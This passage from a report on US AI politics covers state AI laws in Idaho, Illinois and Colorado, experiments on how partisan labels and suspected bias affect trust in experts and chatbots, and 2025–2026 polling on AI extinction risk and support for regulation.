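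In political science, a policy subsystem is the group of officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with a policy area, along with their usual arguments. AI affects so many areas that a bill's supporters can often choose which subsystem to place it in. "Subsystem shopping" is Jacobson and colleagues' term for placing an issue wherever it has the best political prospects, which may mean moving it out of an area where the parties are already divided. It differs from venue shopping, an older term for choosing between institutions, such as a court and a legislature.

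Idaho is the clearest example. In 2019 it became the first state to pass a law on AI in pretrial risk assessment, which uses software to help judge whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. At a committee hearing, supporters warned that algorithms could introduce racial bias. One legislator answered that the systems did not consider race or nationality. A representative of the state's defence lawyers argued that cash bail was the real injustice and that bias in the software was only a theoretical problem.

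The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then shifted to transparency, saying "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The committee narrowly approved the bill, and legislators later removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased. The final version, which passed unanimously, gave the public access to the records behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets.

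The bill's supporters also moved the debate away from criminal justice. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legislators who had opposed the bill became interested, because the debate was now about government use of AI in general. The bill also had powerful business support. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped to draft and amend it. Those companies lose customers when courts release more defendants without bail.

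The new frame may not be the only reason the vote was unanimous, because the bill changed at the same time. Legislators who disliked the demand for proof of fairness no longer had to vote for it. Experts worried mainly about bias got a law that let them inspect the software but did not require anyone to correct it. This counts as binding law on the ladder of uptake, although the government adopted only part of the advice.

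Illinois moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 its legislature required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. A House committee advanced the bill without debate, and the Chamber of Commerce registered its support. On the floor, a Republican representative called it "a good, you know, personal protection bill". Two years later, an amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican representative defended it as a modest first step, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

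Between the Illinois votes, the problem changed from privacy to racial bias and the policy tool changed from notifying applicants to reporting to the state, so the votes can't show which change mattered more. They suggest that the early agreement may have been shallow. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Democrats accepted the 2019 law as a first step towards stronger rules and some Republicans as a way to avoid them. One Democrat worried that simply notifying applicants would give employers cover to use AI while discrimination continued.

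### Whether academic witnesses made the difference in Colorado

Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart with very different votes. The 2021 law, on discrimination in insurance pricing, required insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.

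The 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools and set up a working group to develop longer-term rules. Six academics, more than any other kind of witness, gave evidence on how well the technology worked and whether it was biased, and all six supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. This time some Republicans voted in favour, including outspoken opponents of the insurance bill.

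The academics may deserve credit because largely the same legislators considered both bills, and the second was hardly milder than the first. It stopped public agencies from buying a product, which is a strong measure by Republican standards. The survey also supports this explanation, since legislators in both parties ranked academics highly on the ethics of AI. In Idaho, a computer science professor's testimony also played a key role in the debate.

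But the bills differed in nearly every other way. The insurance bill regulated private companies, while the facial recognition bill limited what the government could do, which many Republicans find easier to support. Insurers have lobbied for a long time, and they opposed their bill together. Clearview AI was founded in 2017 and had little lobbying experience, and users of facial recognition were divided. A representative of Colorado's police chiefs favoured a pause, while the head of a group that shares information among agencies spoke of benefits for public safety. Racial discrimination dominated the insurance debate but was only one of several concerns about facial recognition. The facial recognition bill also covered schools, which made the debate less purely about policing.

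These differences may explain why academics testified. Sponsors tend to invite witnesses who will help them, and researchers are more likely to testify on a technology they have been able to study. If the facial recognition bill already had a chance of Republican support, its sponsors had more reason to look for academics who could reassure undecided members. Illinois's 2019 law won votes from both parties with hardly any outside testimony, so academic witnesses are not necessary for agreement.

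The weakness of the industry opposition is at least as good an explanation as the presence of the academics, and the two may have worked together. Separating their effects would require many hearings in which whether academics appeared was unrelated to the bill, much as Zelizer chose briefings at random. It is also unclear whether legislators saw the six academics as neutral experts or as advocates, since all six spoke for the same side.

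Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their findings don't cover bills that failed because of party conflict. None of the bills they studied dealt with extinction or loss of human control. Those risks might be easier to keep out of existing disputes, because no party has a long record on them. But they may also call for the kind of measure that divided legislators in the survey, such as a well-staffed public agency with the power to regulate companies.

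### Lawmakers since the launch of ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 made AI familiar to politicians who had barely considered it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar risks but disagreed about policy. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Democrats supported regulation more strongly in both years, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the surveys, so growing attention to AI did not at first push the parties apart. The surveys do not show why Republican support grew.

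The parties in Congress have since moved apart on AI. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a journalist at the Washington news outlet NOTUS collected members' public statements and bills on AI and sorted the members into critical, positive and mixed groups. Democrats generally wanted more safeguards, while Republicans mostly favoured a hands-off approach. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that much of the earlier bipartisanship "ground to a halt". Public statements may exaggerate the division, because members also use them to show loyalty to their party.

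State legislators have found it easier to cooperate. *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (Michigan Public, February 2026) reported that legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI and the data centres it runs on, and that the power of big technology companies had disrupted the usual divisions between left and right. President Trump had warned states against regulating AI in December 2025. Six months later, Fortune (2026) found that they were increasingly doing so, with measures on chatbots for children, AI in employment and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. But state lawmakers had also retreated from earlier, broader proposals. The cases from Idaho and Illinois would lead us to expect cooperation on narrower bills.

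An anonymous poll of Ohio legislators in March 2026 suggests that many have yet to adopt a party position. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), 73% of Democrats wanted AI regulated at the federal level and 7% at the state level. Among Republicans, 28% chose the federal government and 40% the states, even though less than three months earlier the president had told states to stay out of AI regulation. The Republicans who chose the states may have been following their party's traditional preference for state power instead of its leader. Only 40 legislators responded, and the percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so a few different answers would change the result considerably.

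These recent surveys and reports record what lawmakers think about regulation but don't test how they respond to experts. The email experiment tested this, but when few legislators had heard their party's leaders say anything about AI. Sending the same six messages again would show whether Republican offices still open an email about AI's harms as readily as one about competition with China.

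## Experiments on how party labels and suspected bias change trust in experts

The email experiment on state legislators left open how readers respond to a sender they suspect of taking sides. Researchers have tested this on members of the public. Some changed who appeared to deliver a message, while others told people about a source's politics and then measured how much they trusted the source.

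### The arithmetic of suspected bias

A reader who discounts a warning from a political opponent may be reasoning sensibly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system poses a serious risk, and then an expert warns that it does. How much the warning should change the reader's mind depends on how likely the expert would be to give it if the risk were real and if it were not. Say the reader puts these probabilities at 90% and 20%. In 100 such situations, the risk would be real in 20, and the expert would warn in 18 of those. The expert would also give 16 false warnings in the other 80. So 18 of the 34 warnings would be right, and the reader's estimate of the risk should rise to about 53%.

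Suppose the reader instead thinks the expert belongs to a camp that wants to regulate technology companies anyway, and would warn with probability 0.7 even without a real risk. That makes 56 false warnings for the same 18 correct ones, so the reader's belief in the risk rises only to 18 in 74, or about 24%. The warning is now very weak evidence, even though the reader still thinks the expert would notice a real danger.

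| Who gives the warning, in the reader's eyes | Chance of a warning if the risk is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even-handed expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 53% |
| An expert who tends to warn regardless | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Someone who usually dismisses such risks | 0.5 | 0.02 | 86% |

The last row shows why an unexpected messenger can be more persuasive. The new odds are the old odds (here 1 to 4) multiplied by the ratio of the first probability to the second. That ratio is 4.5 for the even-handed expert, about 1.3 for the suspected one and 25 for the habitual sceptic. The sceptic's ratio is highest because, although the sceptic would miss half of all real dangers, he or she almost never warns without cause. A politician known for opposing technology regulation who called for limits on AI would be in this position.

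Two readers who both start at 20% can therefore end up 29 percentage points apart after reading the same report, even if they disagree only about the expert's bias. Neither becomes less worried, though. A warning would lower a reader's belief in the risk only if the reader thought the expert was more likely to warn when there was no risk than when there was one. If people turn against a claim because an opponent makes it, there must be a cause other than discounting, such as a wish to defend their own side.

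### A scientific journal that endorsed a candidate

In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of this affected people's trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, half of 4,260 American adults read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also saw a reminder of the journal's prestige.

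The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, by 0.85 standard deviations on whether it is well informed and by 0.63 on whether it is unbiased. Among Biden supporters, the first measure rose by only 0.11, and the change in the second was not distinguishable from zero. Trump supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge fell at least as much as their trust in its neutrality, whereas the suspicious reader in the worked example still considers the expert competent.

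The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. Of the Trump supporters who had read about the design, 37% asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement, a relative fall of 38%. The endorsement also lowered trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

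Before the experiment, Zhang had asked people how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This fits with people revising their opinion of the journal in response to news. If the message had only put them in a partisan mood, their earlier expectations should have made no difference. An organisation with a reputation for neutrality may therefore lose more trust from a political act than one that people already regard as partisan.

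Distrust of the journal did not clearly make people doubt claims credited to it. Later in the survey, participants read a statement, credited to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A reminder of the endorsement had no measurable effect on whether they believed the statement. But most Americans had heard arguments about climate change for years, and their belief in a new claim about AI might depend more on its source.

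Endorsing a candidate is also a much more partisan act than publishing a risk assessment, even one that recommends regulation. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. That is reassuring for AI researchers who call for safety testing or licensing. But they can't assume the public will see them as neutral, because *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that what scientists say about contested risks affects both their credibility and the politics people attribute to them. Zhang's experiment didn't include a version in which *Nature* criticised Trump without endorsing Biden, so it can't show where between advocacy and endorsement trust starts to fall. Zhang also didn't follow up with the participants, so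 the loss of trust may have been brief.

### A chatbot accused of favouring the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured persuasion instead of trust, and used ChatGPT as the source instead of a human expert. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT tried to change such a belief over three rounds of conversation with each participant.

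Beforehand, a quarter of the participants saw no message about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a direction. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and half of these also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Democrats read about a $1 million donation to President Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of Altman with Trump. All of this was true, so a critic could make the same company look like an ally of either party by choosing which facts to mention.

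Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The message about training data reduced persuasion by 23% on its own, so the details about Altman may have added little. The general warning had no detectable effect. Admitting that a source has limitations therefore seems to do little to reduce its persuasiveness, as long as nobody says whom the bias favours.

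The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and among strong and weak partisans. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more, and an AI model that compared the transcripts rated them as more argumentative. People who were merely discounting ChatGPT's claims would have had no reason to argue harder, so a wish to defend their own side probably played a part. On average, people still moved towards the economists' view, but not as far.

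Such an attack might hurt a human expert either more or less than a chatbot. Most people in the group that saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and people probably have no strong opinion about the politics of most AI research institutes either. But a well-known scientist has a reputation that could either withstand the accusation or make it more believable. The warnings also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so doubts about a source's politics can extend to the officials who consult it.

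The party a source seems to favour may matter more than whether it is human. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written policy message with a label attributing it to an expert AI model, a label attributing it to a human policy expert, or no label. Neither label mentioned a party. The messages changed people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not make them less persuasive.

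### Party labels on a threat assessment

Warnings about foreign threats resemble AI risk more than economics does, since the public can't easily check them and depends on experts with access to restricted information. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* repeated, with changes, an experiment by the political scientist Myrick (2021). In June 2019, Myrick had shown American adults a summary of the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, covering China's military expansion, spying and ability to launch cyber-attacks. Some versions credited the assessment to "nonpartisan experts" and showed the report's cover. Others credited it to the Trump administration and showed a picture of Trump. A fifth of the 2,500 participants read no summary.

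When non-partisan experts were the source, the gap between Republicans and Democrats over whether China was a threat was about a third as large as among people who had read no report. When the Trump administration was the source, the gap was twice as large as in that group. Republicans became more alarmed, while Democrats responded much like those who had read no report. This matches the second row of the table above, where a warning from a suspected source barely changes the reader's belief and does not reverse it.

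Agreement about the threat did not extend to the response. The non-partisan version did not bring the parties closer on whether military force against China would be acceptable, and the Trump version widened the gap between them by about nine percentage points. The state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed were likewise closer on the dangers of AI than on how to regulate it. A neutral source may be able to help the parties agree on how serious a danger is even if they still disagree about what to do.

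The later experiment, in September 2023, added a version credited to the Biden administration and surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. This time the label made little difference. Reading the assessment raised support in both parties for assertive policies, such as more military spending and less trade with China, whichever source it was credited to. None of the gaps between the parties grew by a statistically significant amount. One self-described strong Democrat wrote that they distrusted most of what came from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

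The most likely explanation is that the parties had come to agree about China between the two experiments. People who already believe in a danger have less reason to ask who is warning them about it. But the wording and some of the questions also changed, so the political climate may not fully explain the difference in results. If agreement is the explanation, a partisan label would do the most damage while opinions are still forming, which is also when governments most need an expert assessment.

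The 2023 experiment also partly tested whether a warning is more convincing when it comes from an unexpected messenger. Americans usually associate tough talk about foreign rivals with Republicans, so a warning about China from Biden would be unexpected. Republicans did respond to it, but only about as much as to the other versions. Biden's name had a distinct effect on only one question, where it raised Democrats' support for restricting scientific exchange with China and so brought the parties closer. That looks more like people following their own leader than like the sceptic's warning in the worked example.

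Schwartz and Tierney (2025) found in *Us And Them* that vivid descriptions of a foreign threat reduced polarization only when people also learned that policymakers agreed about the threat. The same combination made people more willing to break the norms that limit the use of force against China. This suggests that endorsements from politicians in both parties could help AI experts more than making their reports more frightening, but that a more united public might favour harsher measures than the experts had in mind.

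No published experiment appears to have attributed the same assessment of AI risk to different parties. The closest, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024), varied both the content and the source of media messages about AI. The messages covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, but not catastrophe or loss of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) used party labels, but attached them to candidates who had used AI deceptively. It measured, among other things, whether people would support halting the development of powerful AI. The results show how people react when their own party misuses AI, but the study didn't test how they react when the other party's experts warn about it.

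### Experiments on how to describe the danger

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone.

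The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, and in the first, the headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm. People in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

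These results address only part of the critics' argument. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but legislatures and ministries have limited time and money. Warnings about extinction could still draw government resources away from work on discrimination, even if they don't reduce public concern about it. Testing this would require asking people, preferably officials, to divide a fixed amount of money or attention between the two.

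Concern also does not necessarily lead to political pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that appeals based on existential risk may be a poor way to mobilise the public, and finds little strong evidence that the 2023 extinction statement and similar warnings increased public interest in regulation. People can accept that a catastrophe is possible and still find it too remote to act on.

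The amount of detail also seems to matter. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, describing AI in a single sentence changed Americans' support for it only slightly. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read a sentence presenting it as social progress, 55% among those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box, and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

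Longer texts had larger effects in a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, policing and education, and others read one on how it would harm them. Those who read the favourable article rated AI's expected effects 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read only a definition of AI, and those who read the unfavourable one rated them 0.80 points lower. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one did not lower it.

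The size of these effects is less certain than it looks because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group had no article to read. This left 829 and 877 people in the article groups and 1,330 in the comparison group, so those who remained in the article groups may have been more attentive or more interested in AI. Each article also combined several arguments, so it is impossible to tell whether job losses or surveillance had more influence.

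People who read about AI's dangers became less likely to believe that science solves problems and more likely to think that it replaces old problems with new ones. Scientists who persuade the public that AI is dangerous may therefore weaken public confidence in science as a whole, even if no one mentions a political party.

### Why Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists

The same worry about new problems appears in surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how Americans saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It used national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults and 13 questions about qualities such as competence, honesty and willingness to correct mistakes. AI scientists were rated lowest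 overall in both 2024 and 2025.

| Average rating from 1 to 5 (higher is more favourable) | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |

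People doubted AI scientists' values and trustworthiness but thought them about as able as other scientists. AI scientists got their lowest rating on unintended consequences. The ratings barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more Americans had started using AI, which counts against the idea that people were simply nervous about something new.

Political ideology explains little of this distrust of AI scientists, which liberals and conservatives share. Distrust of climate scientists is concentrated among conservatives. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in how people rated climate scientists, but for AI scientists it accounted for 7% in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology also helped predict support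 for federal funding of climate research, but not of AI research.

The survey did not separate people who build AI from those who warn about it, so it is unclear whom respondents had in mind when they rated "AI scientists". If they pictured engineers at large AI companies, their distrust could make them more willing to listen to outsiders who warn about those companies' products. But if they also included researchers such as Hinton and Bengio, who helped create the technology and now warn about it, their distrust would count against those warnings.

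More recent surveys are mixed on whether opinion about AI divides by party. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow party lines. Voters may therefore divide by party over AI before they do so over the scientists who study it.

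## American opinion on AI risk as party leaders took sides

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called AI doom a hoax. His statement was a party leader's cue about the risk itself, which experiments can only imitate. If it changed minds, Republicans' worry about AI should have fallen soon afterwards relative to Democrats'. Several pollsters asked about AI that month, so a rough before-and-after test is possible.

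Such a test needs the same question each time, but polls on "concern about AI" measure different things. Some measure whether people believe in the danger, others whether they want the government to regulate AI, and others whether they trust the government to do it well. A voter can believe in the danger and want regulation without trusting the government to regulate well.

### Worry about AI before September 2026

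The clearest figures on extinction come from the polling company YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried that AI would wipe out humanity. By 2026 the liberal figure had risen to 61%, while the conservative figure had barely changed, at 44%. These figures compare liberals with conservatives, and many Democrats call themselves moderates, so the gap between the parties may be smaller.

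Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks the broader question of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose "more concerned than excited". In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats chose it, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The Republican share had fallen by 9 points since 2023, and the Democratic share had risen by 5.

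The national total did not show this. In the full series from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% in every reading up to June 2026. A flat national figure is poor evidence that a party leader's words had no effect, because opposite shifts in the two parties can cancel out.

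Age may explain part of the change. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Younger voters lean Democratic, so they could account for some of the growing concern among Democrats.

YouGov and Pew both found Democrats or liberals becoming more worried about AI. Conservatives' fear of extinction held steady in YouGov's polls, while Republicans' concern about AI in daily life fell in Pew's. These findings are compatible, since someone can grow used to chatbots at work and still fear machines that nobody can control.

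Other polls before September 2026 found small gaps between the parties, and not always in the same direction. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. For *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between February 18 and March 1, 2026, and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

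A Fox News poll that began on February 28 found the opposite. It asked 1,004 registered voters how concerned they were that AI would eventually take control of humans. According to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52% of respondents overall were extremely or very concerned, compared with 58% of Republicans, 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and 63% of very conservative voters.

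The difference in wording could explain why. Conservatives may worry more about being ruled by machines than about extinction. If so, the choice of frame would affect which party takes a warning more seriously. But the two polls also differed in whom they interviewed and how, and neither pollster assigned the wordings at random. The Fox result therefore can't establish that the wording made the difference, but it is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns the wordings.

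The partisan gap a poll finds also depends on how worried people must be to count as concerned. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. So many people meet that low threshold that the parties have little room to differ.

### The polls around September 14

YouGov had published its figures on liberals and conservatives by September 15, so nearly all of the interviews must have come before Trump spoke. The London research firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, a period that began before the statements and ended after them. The conservative outlet The Blaze broke down the answers by 2024 presidential vote in *Poll* (2026).

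Two other pollsters surveyed Americans after the statements. *The Economist* and YouGov asked how serious the risks from AI were, and YouGov published the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked about the speed of AI development, and the Los Angeles Times described the poll in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

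| Poll | Interviews | What respondents said | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Published by September 15 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters |
| Economist/YouGov | September 18–21 | Risks from AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
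| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans |

Each pollster asked a different question, so the last three rows, where the gap goes from 11 points to 24 and 22, do not support the conclusion that Trump's words doubled it. Even within the Politico poll, the gap depends on which answers are counted. Equal shares of Trump and Harris voters (17%) thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk gives 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters, a gap of 9 points. Also adding those who saw a moderate risk gives the 11-point gap in the table.

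A fifth poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship and that most people wanted to slow its development but not stop it. YouGov conducted the interviews from September 16 to 18, after the statements. Days later, however, the Economist/YouGov poll found Democrats nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks very serious.

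Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after party leaders took sides, but published the totals without a party breakdown. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55% of 1,397 adults polled in mid-March 2026 said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. The figure was 53% in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30. Neither the warnings nor the denial seems to have changed national opinion on everyday harm. Pew's series shows why we can infer little about the parties from these totals.

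Even an ideal pair of polls could miss a moderate effect. In a poll of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 6 percentage points, and the margin on the change in that gap between two such polls is about 9 points. Trump's statements would have had to widen the gap by roughly 9 points before anyone could be confident that it had grown.

### What the timing rules out

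Liberals were already 17 points more worried about extinction than conservatives when Trump spoke, so his statement could not have caused that gap. The gap had opened because worry grew among liberals and stayed level among conservatives, whereas a Republican cue that AI doom is a hoax should work mainly by lowering worry on the right.

Party leaders may still have influenced opinion, since September 14 was not the first cue. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and warned states against regulating AI that December. Liberals may have grown more worried partly because a president they opposed was promoting AI, but they may equally have been reacting to the technology itself. In early 2026, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center they were worried about losing their job or working hours to AI.

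Environmental concern is another possible reason. An AP poll released on September 16 found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. People who dislike AI because of the electricity it uses may also be more willing to tell a pollster that it could end humanity.

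Any changes in American opinion in the weeks after September 14 are hard to attribute to a single cause because several events happened at once. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. On September 15, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were headline speakers at a Washington forum that called for stronger controls, so Republicans were hearing opposing messages from their own side.

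These events should have raised worry in both parties, while the hoax claim should have lowered it among Republicans. If the two effects cancelled out, Republican opinion would have appeared unchanged. And if Democrats paid more attention to the warnings than Republicans did, the gap between the parties would have widened even if Trump had said nothing. The calls from company leaders may have influenced opinion less than the headlines suggested, since 74% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

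Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026, so changes in its results mostly reflect people changing their answers rather than differences between samples. A similar panel interviewed before and after September 14 would show whether individual Republicans became less worried, but it could not separate the effect of Trump's words from that of Coxon's resignation. All the September polls were also taken within about two weeks of the statements. Supporters may take longer than that to adopt a leader's view, especially if the leader repeats it through an election campaign.

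### Support for regulation

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, and the gap between them did not widen in the months before September. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans on the Annenberg panel said the government had done too little to regulate AI. By June and July the figures were 80% and 58%, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The overall increase was within the margin of error, but Republicans showed no sign of turning against regulation.

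Press accounts have sometimes overstated this agreement. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* described Democrats, independents and Republicans as holding the view "in roughly equal measure", although the first Annenberg survey had found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

Eichen and colleagues found a smaller partisan gap in April 2025, when 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict AI regulation. Party had no significant effect once they controlled for characteristics such as age, income and ideology. But ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that controlling for one removes much of the effect of the other.

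Most Americans still support regulating AI after hearing the case against it. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many respondents were persuaded by the argument that regulation could harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals before Congress that they were asked about. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

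The parties agree less on more drastic measures. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue. The parties are more sharply divided over international cooperation. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), about six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The state legislators in Jacobson and colleagues' survey divided in much the same way.

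In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, and less to limiting environmental harm. An expert who describes AI risk as a loss of human control therefore appeals to a concern both parties share, while one who stresses the environment or China appeals more to one party. The poll did not test whether those descriptions would change anyone's mind.

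People who want AI regulation also don't necessarily vote on that basis. In a poll from May and June 2026, the online magazine The Argument found that about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top issues. Politicians at that point had little reason to fear that ignoring expert warnings would lose them an election.

Opinion can shift quickly when AI becomes a local matter. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys, which were about four months apart. It rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Most respondents to the second survey had also answered the question in the first.

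### Trust in whoever would regulate

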